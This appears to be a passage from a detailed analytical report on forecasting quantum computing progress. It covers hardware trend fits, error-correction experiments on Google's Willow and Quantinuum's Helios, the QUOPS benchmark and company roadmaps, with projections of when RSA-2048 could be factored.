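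A demanding target makes more sense for breaking encryption, which takes billions of operations. But this task has become easier since the forecast was made. A 2025 method by Craig Gidney of Google needs 1,399 logical qubits rather than 4,100, according to *The CRQC Scorecard*. That change alone would move the forecast date two or three years earlier.

### Newer data, similar methods

Le Régent fitted exponential trends to experiments from 1998 to 2025. He then projected when each type of hardware would have both 10,000 physical qubits and an error rate below 0.1 percent. He calls this combination "utility scale" but admits that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

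| Hardware | Qubit count doubles every | Error rate halves every | Projected date for both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral atoms | 1.4 years | 2.3 years | 2025 |
| Superconducting circuits | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2039 |
| Semiconductor spins | 2.6 years | 1.2 years | 2050 |
| Trapped ions | 5.0 years | 2.4 years | 2056 |

His text gives 2038 as the year when trapped-ion computers reach 10,000 qubits, but his growth rate implies 2056. Going from 100 qubits in 2023 to 10,000 takes 6.6 doublings of five years each.

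The trend lines fit well, with time accounting for 88 to 98 percent of the variation in qubit counts and error rates. But Le Régent cites only five experiments for the superconducting qubit count and three for each semiconductor trend, and almost any three rising points lie close to some exponential. A line can also fit well even when progress has slowed, as happened with the energy efficiency of computers. He notes that the latest error rates for trapped ions, superconducting circuits and neutral atoms are all worse than their trend lines predict, so progress seems to be slowing on error rates, the measure that Sevilla and Riedel trusted least.

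His superconducting rates can serve as a check on the 2020 forecast. The table below shows the index calculated from these rates, starting from an error rate of 0.3 percent in 2020.

| Assumption | Index reaches 1 | Index reaches 4,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Start from 127 qubits in 2023, his record | 2031 | 2054 |
| Start from 433 qubits in 2022, IBM's larger chip | 2028 | 2050 |
| Start from 127 qubits, but errors stop falling at 0.1% | 2036 | 2067 |

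The dates in the first two rows are close to the 2020 forecast's medians of 2030 and 2050. This agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to, because both forecasts assume that the two exponential trends continue, and some of the same machines probably appear in both datasets. In the first row, the error rate falls to about three per ten million operations by 2054, 10,000 times lower than the superconducting record in the survey. If the error rate stalls at 0.1 percent instead, the date for RSA-2048 becomes 13 years later, which is outside the original 90 percent range. Over a period this long, the trend in gate errors affects the forecast more than the choice of starting chip.

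*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) keeps the target of 10⁻¹⁸ but replaces the line through six records with one that about a fifth of the superconducting error rates lie below. This change is sensible because a single exceptional machine or optimistic announcement has less influence on the new line.

### The neutral-atom trend

The 2020 forecast left out neutral atoms, which barely mattered at the time but have since produced the fastest growth in qubit counts. In *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation*, Menssen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted trends to the best results and found that qubit counts had grown about 1.8-fold a year, doubling every 1.2 years, while gate error rates had fallen by about 40% a year, halving every 1.4 years.

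Le Régent had found that neutral-atom error rates halved only every 2.3 years. Over ten years, his rate gives a 20-fold improvement, while the newer rate from Menssen and colleagues gives about 165-fold. The rates may differ partly because Menssen and colleagues left early pioneering experiments out of their fit. They also note that older papers mostly reported how well two atoms became entangled, while newer ones report the error of a particular gate, so the series does not measure quite the same thing throughout.

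Their plan repeats the main weakness of the 2020 index. Research groups often pursue size and accuracy separately, and Menssen and colleagues acknowledge that the largest arrays do not usually have the best gates. They therefore also plot complete systems, which demonstrate both qubit count and gate control. Le Régent's projected date of 2025 for neutral atoms combines separate records for size and accuracy. In July 2026, the plan still described the gap between them as an engineering problem.

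Menssen and colleagues think that if the past decade's rates of improvement continue, neutral-atom computers could become useful within the next decade, provided they reach 100,000 to a million qubits. If the number of atoms grew 1.8-fold a year, it would rise from 6,100 in 2024 to 100,000 by about 2029 and a million by 2033. These researchers know the hardware well, but many of them build it, and several work for companies that sell it. Le Régent, whose survey also put neutral atoms first, works for Pasqal, a French maker of neutral-atom machines.

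Much of the past growth came from equipment that laboratories could buy or adapt. Devices that steer laser beams let them sort atoms into complete arrays, light modulators created thousands of traps at once, and laser stabilisation methods from atomic clocks improved the gates. More powerful fibre lasers then made larger arrays possible. The number of atoms that a laboratory can trap still depends mainly on laser power, and Menssen and colleagues expect that machines of useful size will probably need new ways of generating and controlling light, such as optical circuits on chips. The trend up to 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how fast qubit counts will grow once laboratories have to develop that equipment themselves.

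## Error-corrected quantum devices from 2024 to 2026

Sevilla and Riedel assumed in their 2020 forecast that larger codes would have lower logical error rates once physical error rates were below the threshold, although no machine had yet clearly demonstrated this. Experiments since 2024 have measured how fast the logical error rate falls as codes get larger, so forecasters can now estimate a larger code's performance from a measured rate.

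### Parity checks and decoding

A three-bit code shows how parity checks locate errors. Suppose a machine stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and repeatedly checks whether the first two bits match and whether the last two match. If a single bit flips, the machine can tell which one, because flipping the first bit makes only the first pair differ, flipping the third makes only the second pair differ, and flipping the middle bit makes both differ. The checks give the same results for 000 and 111, so they don't reveal the stored value. But if the first two bits of 000 flip, giving 110, only the second pair differs, so the machine flips the third bit and ends up with 111, the wrong value.

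Qubits can also undergo phase flips, which change the sign between the two parts of a superposition. The surface code handles both kinds of error with a square grid of data qubits and a second set of qubits between them. Each qubit in the second set measures a parity of up to four neighbouring data qubits. These measurements can be wrong, so the machine repeats them every cycle. A program on an ordinary computer, called the decoder, finds results that changed from one cycle to the next and works out which errors most likely caused the changes. If the decoder falls behind the machine, a backlog of unprocessed results slows the computation.

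The three-bit code has a code distance of 3, because three flips turn 000 into 111 without causing any mismatch. A code with an odd distance d can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, so it takes at least (d + 1)/2 to cause a logical error. A distance-2 code can detect a single error but can't locate it, and so can't correct it.

If physical errors are independent, the formula behind the 2020 forecast gives the approximate logical error rate per cycle, ε. With its constants gathered into A, it reads

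ε(d) = A × (p/p₀)^((d+1)/2),

where p is again the physical error rate and p₀ the threshold. Raising the distance by two adds one to the exponent. The logical error rate therefore falls by the same factor each time:

Λ = ε(d)/ε(d+2) ≈ p₀/p.

This suppression factor, Λ, determines how large a code has to be. Lowering the error rate a billion-fold requires increasing the code distance by 60 if Λ is 2, by 18 if Λ is 10 and by 12 if Λ is 50. That is why *A Fault-Tolerant Honeycomb Memory* (2021) treats raising Λ from 2 to 10 as extremely valuable and raising it from 10 to 50 as far less important.

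### Google's Willow chip

In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Acharya, Aghababaie-Beni and colleagues (2024) ran surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on Willow, Google's 105-qubit superconducting chip. The distance-7 code used 101 qubits: 49 for data, 48 for checks and four to deal with leakage, which happens when a qubit leaves its two working states. The team compared it with the average results from nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on different parts of the same chip.

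Λ was 2.14 ± 0.02. The distance-7 code had a logical error rate of 0.143 percent per cycle. It preserved its information for 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit, which lasted 119 microseconds. If the code had not outlasted that qubit, a user who only wanted to store one qubit would do better to use the physical qubit without error correction.

One error in 700 cycles is still far too many for a long computation. To reach one in a million, the rate has to fall another 1,430-fold. At Λ = 2.14, that takes ten more steps, from distance 7 to distance 27, which would reduce the rate 2,000-fold. Nine steps would reduce it only 940-fold. A surface code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits, or 1,457 at distance 27. Acharya and colleagues give the same distance and qubit count.

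The estimate is based on results from a slow, accurate decoder that processed the data after the experiment. On a similar 72-qubit chip, a decoder that kept up with the machine's 1.1-microsecond cycle achieved a Λ of 2.0, compared with 2.18 for the slow one. The same calculation with the faster decoder gives a code distance of 29 and 1,681 qubits.

Better physical qubits would change the estimate much more. Halving the physical error rate doubles Λ, and by the scaling rule this cuts the logical error rate at distance 27 by a factor of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000. With Λ doubled, a code could reach one error in a million at distance 15, using 449 qubits.

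### Quantinuum's color code

Two years later, Quantinuum's trapped-ion computer Helios, which has better gates, achieved a much higher Λ (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*). The experiment used the color code, which arranges its data qubits in a triangle tiled mostly with hexagons. Each tile is used to check for both kinds of error. Each run prepared a logical state, went through 20 rounds of checks and measured the result.

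| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Logical errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

The fitted Λ is 12, with a likely range of 10 to 15. The first step reduced errors about 14-fold and the second about 8-fold. That difference may well be due to chance, because there were only three failures at distance 7, but the data can't rule out that Λ was already falling.

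The widely reported rate of five errors per million is for storing a logical qubit through one round of checks, and logical operations had higher error rates. The team ran random sequences of up to 209 two-qubit Clifford gates, a limited set that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently, then reversed each sequence to check whether the qubits returned to their starting state. The error rate per operation was 950 per million without encoding, 700 at distance 3 and 70 at distance 5. That gives a Λ of about 9, but the likely range is roughly 5 to 17, and two distances aren't enough to test whether the rate falls by a constant factor as distance increases. Helios doesn't have enough qubits to run two distance-7 blocks.

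If Λ = 12, increasing the code distance from 7 to 9 would bring the error rate from the distance-7 memory result below one in a million. A color code of distance d needs (3d² − 1)/2 physical qubits, including check qubits, or 121 at distance 9.

| Target error rate per cycle | Willow, Λ = 2.14 | Helios, Λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Distance 27, 1,457 qubits | Distance 9, 121 qubits |
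| One in ten billion | Distance 51, 5,201 qubits | Distance 17, 433 qubits |
| One in a trillion | Distance 63, 7,937 qubits | Distance 21, 661 qubits |

These are the qubits needed to store one logical qubit, and a computer would need many more for operations. If later steps on Helios only matched the 8-fold reduction between distances 5 and 7, reaching one error in ten billion would take 541 qubits instead of 433. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, an outside expert, thought a scaled-up version could do useful fault-tolerant computation with fewer than a million physical qubits.

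Helios is accurate but slow. Lavasani and colleagues report that their neural-network decoders took 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per round, about a tenth of the time Helios takes to run one. A round on Helios therefore takes a few milliseconds, thousands of times as long as on Willow. A billion rounds at three milliseconds each would take 35 days, compared with 18 minutes on Willow.

The number of physical qubits needed also depends on the error-correcting code. Bravyi and Cross (2023) calculated in *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory* that a different family of codes could store 12 logical qubits in 288 physical qubits at a physical error rate of 0.1 percent. The surface code would need nearly 3,000 for the same protection.

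### Whether the rule holds for larger codes

The table assumes that errors are independent, that the logical error rate can keep falling indefinitely, and that qubits in a big machine are as good as those in a small one. Experiments have tested all three assumptions, with mixed results.

Errors on Google's chips are not fully independent. Acharya and colleagues deliberately added errors and measured how the logical error rate changed. It followed a power of the physical error rate, as theory predicts, but the exponent was about 80 percent of the predicted value. They suspect that correlated errors caused the shortfall. If the same shortfall applied at code distance 27, halving the physical error rate would reduce logical errors about 2,350-fold instead of 16,000-fold. They estimate that leakage and unwanted interactions between qubits made up 17 percent of the error budget, and they expect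 these errors to matter more as others become rarer.

On Helios, errors in one round of checks were correlated only with errors in the same round and the rounds immediately before and after it. This is good evidence that errors did not persist over many rounds, which would have made them especially hard for a decoder to correct.

The most serious departure from the rule is an error floor, an error rate that larger codes can't reduce further. To look for one without building a huge surface code, Google used repetition codes, which work like the three-bit example and protect against only one kind of error at a time. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) found a floor near one error in a million, caused by a high-energy event like those cosmic rays produce. Redesigned junctions on later chips removed that floor. Acharya and colleagues then ran a distance-29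 repetition code for 20 billion cycles and found another floor, at about one error in ten billion.

About once an hour, a burst of errors struck some 30 neighbouring qubits at once, for reasons the team didn't know. Between distances 5 and 11, the logical error rate had fallen by a steady factor of 8.4 per step, and nothing in those results indicated that the trend would end above distance 15. Until engineers remove the bursts, adding qubits cannot bring Willow to its estimated error rate of one in a trillion.

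No one has searched as extensively for an error floor on Helios. The distance-7 runs total 580,000 rounds, too few to reveal a floor at one error in ten million. Running a single block for ten billion rounds would take nearly a year at three milliseconds per round. Lavasani and colleagues leave error floors to future work and expect researchers to need indirect methods, because failures are becoming too rare to count.

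The evidence on whether devices maintain their quality as they grow is more encouraging. On Willow, the share of checks that detected an error rose from 7.7 percent at distance 3 to 8.5 percent at distance 5 and 8.7 percent at distance 7. Google attributes the rise to edge effects and stray couplings and expects it to level off. On Helios, the share stayed about the same at all three distances.

Large chips also contain some bad qubits. *Error-Corrected Memory and Logic on a Heavy-Hex Superconducting-Qubit Processor* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes a code spread across a 156-qubit IBM chip, with the checks rearranged to avoid the worst components. Together with a decoder that accounted for the chip's noise, this lowered logical error probabilities by up to 35 percent, although part of the gain came from discarding runs in which leakage was likely. A few bad components need not ruin a large machine,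 but nobody has yet tested the scaling rule on a chip with the 1,457 qubits that Google's estimate requires.

### IBM's 70 logical qubits

The experiment with the most logical qubits detected errors but did not correct them. IBM (2026) announced on 30 July 2026 that it and the University of Chicago had run a computation on 70 logical qubits, and called this one of the largest known demonstrations of error correction. Some later reports date the result to November. The underlying paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), describes the method as error detection. The machine used 70 data qubits and 27 check qubits, close to a distance-2 code. When a check found an error, the researchers discarded the run.

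Martiel and colleagues kept about one run in 1,700. Because superconducting machines are fast, they still collected 2,051 samples in 16 minutes. However, the number of runs needed rises steeply with the size of the computation. If errors are independent, a circuit with twice as many gates would yield about one usable run in three million, and collecting the same number of samples would take at least 19 days. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone can't scale indefinitely. With an error-correcting code, by contrast, a longer computation requires only a modest increase in code distance.

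The experiment aimed to perform a computation that ordinary computers couldn't reproduce and still show that the output was good. Its 2,415 two-qubit gates were all Clifford gates, so the researchers could measure how close the machine came to the intended state. They then added 468 T gates, which make a circuit hard to simulate, only where they would not disturb the checks. This let the researchers guarantee a fidelity of at least 0.284, where 1 means a perfect match. Error detection reduced the effective gate error rate about tenfold.

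The claim to have outperformed ordinary computers did not hold for long. By August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) had calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 outputs in 37 minutes on 256 graphics processors (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*). In December, Rojas was still reporting that no supercomputer could check the result in a reasonable time.

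IBM and Chicago responded with a 64-qubit version arranged in a ring, which Manabe and colleagues judged too hard for their method. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues reproduced this version too (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, 2026). Eight graphics processors generated the samples in 864 seconds with a fidelity of at least 0.908, while the quantum machine took 870 seconds and reached 0.349. The checks had made this easier because they left few places for T gates early in the circuit, and late T gates add little work for an ordinary computer. The competing technology had improved faster than expected, as it had with IBM's Josephson machine.

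Discarding some runs can still lower the error rate of an error-corrected device. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, stored two logical qubits in 20 data qubits on Helios. Without discarding any runs, they measured 46 errors per million rounds for each logical qubit. When they discarded the 0.4 percent of runs in which the decoder was least certain, the rate fell to about nine per million. However, only about 0.2 percent of all runs would have failed, so roughly half or more of the discarded runs would have succeeded.

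### Which logical qubits can scale

In *Scalable logical qubits*, Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026) propose criteria for comparing such results. A logical qubit must survive repeated error correction and support every type of quantum operation, with decoding in real time. Its error rate must fall predictably as the code grows, and there must be a credible way to run hundreds or thousands of copies without losing quality. All three researchers work for companies that develop quantum computers, but the criteria don't obviously favour one kind of hardware.

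| Experiment | Repeated correction | Operations and decoding | Error falls with code size | Logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow surface code | Yes | Memory only; real-time decoding at distance 5 on a sister chip | Yes, distances 3 to 7 | 1 |
| Helios color code | Yes | Clifford gates; decoded afterwards | Yes, 3 to 7 in memory and 3 to 5 for gates | 1 at distance 7, 2 for gates |
| Helios 20-qubit code | Yes | Clifford gates; decoded afterwards | Yes, between two related codes | 2 |
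| IBM and Chicago | No | Clifford and T gates; runs with detected errors discarded | Not tested | 70 |

None of the four experiments in the table meets all the criteria. Both Helios experiments lack protected T gates, which a computer needs to run arbitrary quantum algorithms. The number of logical qubits is a particularly bad guide to progress, since the experiment with the most is the only one that corrected no errors. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the company Infleqtion used a distance-2 code to detect errors in 30 logical qubits encoded in 80 atoms.

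Read strictly, the criteria also exclude the surface code and the color code, because they allow the number of physical qubits per logical qubit to grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). In both codes the distance grows in that proportion, and the number of qubits grows with the square of the distance. Troyer and colleagues may not have intended this exclusion, but the condition favours denser codes such as those of Bravyi and Cross.

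Troyer and colleagues expect useful computations to begin at about 100 logical qubits with error rates around one in ten billion, the level at which Google found its second error floor. By the estimates above, just storing those logical qubits would take about 520,000 physical qubits of Willow's quality or 43,000 of Helios's.

### Extrapolating in size and in time

Extrapolating to larger codes is much better supported than extrapolating to later years. The scaling rule comes from a theory that also gives the conditions under which the rule should fail, and researchers can look for those failures. A single new experiment could also refute the rule's predictions. If Λ stays at 12, a distance-9 color code on ions as good as those in Helios should make about four errors in ten million rounds, and researchers could test this by building a machine with 121 such qubits.

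The scaling rule doesn't predict when anyone will build a 1,457-qubit chip. At Le Régent's rate for superconducting hardware, a doubling every 2.6 years, Google's chip would grow from 105 qubits in 2024 to that size in about ten years. If the count doubled every year, it would take less than four. Both estimates assume the same Λ and the same code, so even a perfectly accurate scaling rule would not help to choose between them. The requirement may also shrink in the meantime. According to *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), which reports logical error rates well below 1 percent per round on IBM's Nighthawk r2, better components should lower the rate further, but improvements of several orders of magnitude will require larger arrays.

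The rise in Λ from 2.14 on Willow in 2024 to 12 on Helios in 2026 does not establish a trend, because there are only two points and they come from different kinds of qubit running different codes at very different speeds. Treated as a trend, it would be a doubling every ten months.

Λ rises when engineers make physical errors rarer or less harmful. On Helios, for example, a new method of pumping leaked ions back into their working states cut the distance-5 error rate eightfold compared with a version that relied on circuit design alone. On Google's chips, removing leakage from data qubits raised Λ by 35 percent. A forecaster can calculate how another such improvement would change the size of a code, but the scaling rule is no basis for expecting one every ten months.

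## Measures of quantum computing power and what their trends predict

To predict when larger quantum computers will arrive, a forecaster needs a measure of progress that people have recorded for several years. Researchers have proposed quantum counterparts of Moore's law based on three measures: the number of qubits, the amount of computation needed to simulate a quantum chip on an ordinary computer, and a test score called quantum volume. In September 2026 researchers proposed a fourth measure, QUOPS, designed to compare what machines can do with what real problems require.

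### Rose's law

In 2003 Geordie Rose, the founder of D-Wave, had one working qubit and expected to have two within six months. He suggested that the number of qubits would then double every year. An early investor in D-Wave called this Rose's law because it reminded him of Moore's prediction. Rose had less data to extrapolate from than Moore, who had five data points.

The investor's chart in steve.blog's *roses law for quantum computers* (2012) also converted qubits into computing power, assuming that power grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Quantum computers would then overtake conventional ones almost immediately. A year later they would outperform all the computers on Earth combined, and a year after that they would solve problems that no conventional computer could, even one built from all the matter in the universe. He cautioned that D-Wave's machines were built only for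 discrete optimisation, and that he trusted the qubit counts more than their link to performance.

The link between qubit counts and performance failed first. In a 2013 test, a D-Wave machine solved the problem that suited it best about 3,600 times faster than the best conventional software on a single workstation, far short of outperforming every computer on Earth. The trend in qubit counts held until 2020, when D-Wave passed 5,000. In steve.blog's *scaling quantum computing 17 years of roses law* (2020), the investor described a doubling every year for the first decade and every two years after that. He admitted having no particular reason to put the break in 2013, and said that a single line through all 17 years would show a doubling about every 18 months.

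D-Wave's next machine, released in 2025, has about 4,400 qubits, according to Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker*. Even at the slowest of the investor's three rates, it would have had about 25,000. D-Wave still presented the machine as its most advanced, so by then the qubit count no longer measured what the company was trying to improve.

### Neven's law

Neven claimed that the conventional computing power needed to reproduce a quantum chip's results was growing doubly exponentially. Scientific American's *A New “Law” Suggests Quantum Supremacy Could Happen This Year* describes the three comparisons behind this claim, made over about three months. In December 2018 a laptop could reproduce a calculation by Google's best chip. In January an improved chip required a powerful desktop computer, and by February Neven's team was running jobs on a million processors.

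Suppose a chip starts with n₀ qubits, the number doubles every T years, and simulating n qubits takes about 2ⁿ steps. After t years the simulation takes

2^(n₀ × 2^(t/T))

steps. One of the two exponentials comes from quantum mechanics and would be there even if the hardware never improved. The physicist Jonathan Dowling therefore called the law a trivial observation, at least for experts, in Quantum Pundit's *On The Dowling-"Neven" Law* (2019). The other exponential, the growth of the chips themselves, is an ordinary hardware trend and needs ordinary evidence.

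There was very little data to support a doubly exponential rate of growth in quantum computing power. An article in The Conversation pointed out that a handful of prototypes from a year or less would fit many other curves. In *Quanta of Solace*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was reluctant to fit any curve to a set of numbers that had not yet passed about 50, although he thought the progress was real and that sceptics now had to explain where it would stop. Andrew Childs of the University of Maryland doubted the doubly exponential rate because conventional computers and their algorithms were improving too.

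Neven expected Google to perform a calculation beyond the reach of conventional computers in 2019, and Google announced one that year. The number of qubits in Google's leading chips then took about five years to double, from 53 in 2019 to 70 in 2023 and 105 in 2024 (Camps, Rrapaj and colleagues, *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing*, 2025). This doesn't refute Neven's law, because he never gave a doubling time. But the law is compatible with doubling every three months or every five years, so it is of little use for forecasting.

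In *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*, Starr (2026) describes a 19-second computation that might take a supercomputer a century, a ratio of about 170 million. Such ratios don't form a trend, because the tasks differ and better conventional methods can quickly shrink them. Researchers simulated IBM's experiment with 70 logical qubits within weeks of its announcement.

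### Quantum volume

IBM's quantum volume measures the performance of a whole machine. A score of 2ⁿ means the machine can run random circuits with n qubits and n layers of two-qubit gates. For each circuit, a conventional computer calculates which outputs are more likely than the median. To pass, the quantum machine must produce one of these outputs more than two-thirds of the time. A perfect machine would do so about 85 percent of the time, and one that produced only noise would do so half the time.

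*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) lists nine IBM results. Quantum volume rose from 2³ in November 2018 to 2⁹ in May 2022, doubling every seven months on average. The next two doublings took more than three years, until August 2025.

The exponential growth comes mostly from writing the score as a power of two. Each doubling means a circuit with one more qubit and one more layer, so over nearly seven years IBM went from circuits with 3 qubits and 3 layers to circuits with 11 of each. The notation also exaggerates differences between machines. Quantinuum reached 2²⁵ in September 2025, about 16,000 times IBM's best score, but Proctor and colleagues estimate that its machine could run circuits only about five times as large.

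The test also becomes impossible for machines large enough to be interesting, because the computation needed to find the likely outputs on a conventional computer grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

### How the QUOPS benchmark works

Ezratty argued in 2023 that qubits have too many separate measures of quality for one exponential to describe their progress. Proctor and colleagues address this by measuring how large a circuit a machine can run, regardless of which combination of qubit count, error rate and wiring allows it.

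Their test circuits alternate between two kinds of layer. One pairs the qubits at random and applies a CNOT, a standard two-qubit gate, to each pair. The other rotates every qubit by a random angle about a random axis. The size of a circuit, s, is the number of rotations plus twice the number of CNOTs, so each gate counts once for every qubit it acts on.

A machine passes at a given size if the average polarization of its circuits is at least 1/√e, or about 0.61, with 95 percent confidence. Polarization measures how much of the intended operation survives the noise, from 1 for a perfect run to 0 when only noise is left. To estimate it without simulating the circuit, the researchers run the circuit followed by its reverse, which should return the qubits to a known state.

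The QUOPS score is the size of the largest circuit that passes and has an allowed shape. A circuit with w qubits must have a size between w² and w³, so a 6-qubit circuit must have a size between 36 and 216. This rule excludes circuits that are too narrow or too shallow, which conventional computers can easily simulate.

| Machine | Physical qubits | Qubits used for the best score | QUOPS score | Speed (QUOPS per second) |
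|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 6 | 216 | 20,000,000 |
| ibm_boston | 156 | 6 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 56 | 12 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios-1 | 98 | 16 | 1,504 | 303 |

None of the four machines used more than about a fifth of its qubits for its best score. IBM's has the most qubits and the lowest score. At current error rates, most of the advertised qubits can't contribute to a computation of this kind.

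Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines score about seven times as high as the superconducting ones, partly because they can bring any two ions together. On Willow and ibm_boston, a gate between distant qubits requires extra gates to connect them, and each extra gate can fail. Proctor and colleagues, several of whom work for Quantinuum, acknowledge that circuits with random pairings are probably harder to fit onto a chip than most useful algorithms, so the benchmark may understate what the superconducting chips can do.

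The ranking reverses for speed, and Willow performs about 66,000 times as many operations per second as Helios after allowing for the repetitions that noisy results require. *Computer Science Challenges in Quantum Computing* (Palsberg, Cong and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single aggregate measure can hide such trade-offs. A forecaster who follows only the QUOPS score would miss this difference, one of the largest between the two technologies.

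Machines can also trade speed for circuit size. Statistical processing can extract information from a circuit with a polarization of only 1 percent if the machine runs the circuit about 10,000 times. Counting such circuits raises Willow's score to 651 and Helios's to 20,442, although these figures are partly extrapolated from smaller circuits. Helios would then need about 20 hours to produce the equivalent of one clean run.

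### Extending the line to RSA-2048

QUOPS scores go back less than two years, so Proctor and colleagues converted old quantum volume results into approximate scores to obtain a trend. For Quantinuum, they used 23 results from 2020 to 2025 and added the two direct QUOPS measurements from 2026. The conversion seems reasonable, since it gives H2-1 a score of about 1,100 in April 2025, not far below the 1,320 they measured a year later.

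Proctor and colleagues also expressed two well-studied problems as QUOPS scores. Gidney estimated in 2025 that factoring RSA-2048 requires 1,399 logical qubits and about 700 million three-qubit operations called Toffoli gates. Proctor and colleagues calculated what size of QUOPS circuit would use as many T gates, which are among the most resource-intensive operations on an error-corrected machine. Assuming four T gates for each Toffoli gate and about 22 for each rotation, they got a score of about 250 million. Calculating an energy level of FeMoco, a molecule that is hard to study with conventional methods, would require a score of about 340 million.

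| | Quantinuum | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Results behind the trend | 25 | 9 |
| Doubling time | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| Score in 2026 | 1,504 | 204 |
| Doublings needed to reach 250 million | 17 | 20 |
| Years needed | 24 | 42 |
| Date | about 2050 | about 2068 |

The target adds little uncertainty to the projected dates. If each Toffoli took seven T gates instead of four, the required score would rise to 420 million, which would delay Quantinuum's date by about a year and IBM's by less than two years.

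The growth rate is a much bigger problem. Quantinuum's estimated scores rose from about 75 in January 2020 to about 690 in June 2023, doubling roughly once a year. The next doubling took a little over two years, until September 2025. IBM's estimates doubled about every 13 months until May 2022 and then rose by only 50% over the next three years. Individual estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, so the exact rates are uncertain, but growth in both companies' scores seems to have slowed at about the same time. At its slower recent pace, Quantinuum would need until the 2060s.

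Even if the rate were steady, the data would cover too few years to support such a long forecast. Under Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula, a 24-year forecast from six years of data has a typical error of about 11 times the yearly volatility, and the error for IBM's 42-year forecast is larger.

### Where the old trend should end

Proctor and colleagues don't believe in the dates either. They expect machines that compute directly on physical qubits to fall below the line. If errors occur with probability ε for each unit of circuit size, the polarization of a circuit of size s is about e^(−εs). It stays above the pass mark of e^(−1/2) only while

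s ≤ 1/(2ε).

Helios's score implies an ε of about 1 in 3,000. A score of 250 million would require an ε of 2 errors per billion, and adding qubits would not help. The researchers would be surprised to see physical qubits score much above 10,000. At Quantinuum's average rate, the trend line passes 10,000 in about 2030, so for its last 20 years the extrapolation predicts scores that they don't expect this kind of machine to reach.

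Error correction removes the ceiling, because larger codes can keep lowering the logical error rate by the suppression factor, but so far it has lowered the score. The team encoded up to eight logical qubits on Helios in the Steane code, which uses seven physical qubits per logical qubit and has distance 3. The encoded processor scored 40, compared with 1,504 without encoding, and its speed fell from 303 to 4.9 QUOPS per second.

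Part of the reason is that rotations by arbitrary angles are easy on physical qubits but hard on encoded ones. An encoded processor has to approximate them with T gates, each of which requires a specially prepared state. The team chose the Steane code for its simplicity, so Helios could score higher than 40. The first version scored 24, and the second reached 40 by preparing the special states better. The third also scored 40 but ran almost four times as fast as the second. These gains all came from changes to software and code design on the same hardware.

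Proctor and colleagues then calculated what larger machines could do with and without encoding.

| Hypothetical machine | Two-qubit error rate | Score without encoding | Score with encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 5,000 to 50,000 qubits | 0.1% | about 330 | 2,000 to 270,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 fully connected qubits | 0.01% | about 10,000 | up to 2.2 million |

In the grid design, ten times as many qubits give 135 times the score, so each doubling of the qubit count roughly quadruples the score. Because the score grows faster than the qubit count, encoded machines could outpace the old trend. But the best of these machines still falls short of what breaking RSA-2048 requires by a factor of more than 100. The fully connected design also assumes an error rate one third of the best trapped-ion result in Le Régent's survey.

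Whether the score grows faster in calendar time depends on how quickly makers add qubits. If the number of qubits on superconducting chips keeps doubling every 2.6 years, the rate Le Régent found, Google would go from 105 qubits in 2024 to 50,000 in about 2048. The projected score of 270,000 would be close to the roughly 230,000 that IBM's trend line gives for that year. If the number of qubits doubled every year instead, a 50,000-qubit grid could arrive by about 2033. Error correction makes much faster growth in the score possible, but only for makers who also add qubits faster than before.

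Even a machine with a high score would need to run at about 5,700 QUOPS per second to break RSA-2048 in five days. Willow and ibm_boston exceed that speed on physical qubits, but Helios is about 19 times too slow, and its encoded processor is more than 1,000 times too slow.

### What the roadmaps require

Companies plan to improve their quantum computers much faster than these trends imply. Camps and colleagues, who work at a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre, collected the public roadmaps of ten makers. All ten project large gains, and the most ambitious amount to a billionfold increase in the number of operations within five years.

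| Maker | Target | Year |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 200 logical qubits, 100 million gates | 2029 |
| Quantinuum | Hundreds of logical qubits, one error in ten billion operations | 2029 |
| IonQ | 80,000 logical qubits, 2 million physical qubits | 2030 |
| IBM | 2,000 logical qubits, a billion gates | 2033 or later |
| IQM | 7,200 logical qubits, one error in a billion operations | 2033 |
| Google | 1 million physical qubits | No date |

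IBM plans to build a machine by 2033 that is roughly the size needed to break RSA-2048, about 35 years before its trend line reaches that size. IonQ's roadmap goes from 64 physical qubits in 2025 to 2 million in 2030, a doubling every four months. In Le Régent's survey, the record for trapped ions had doubled every five years.

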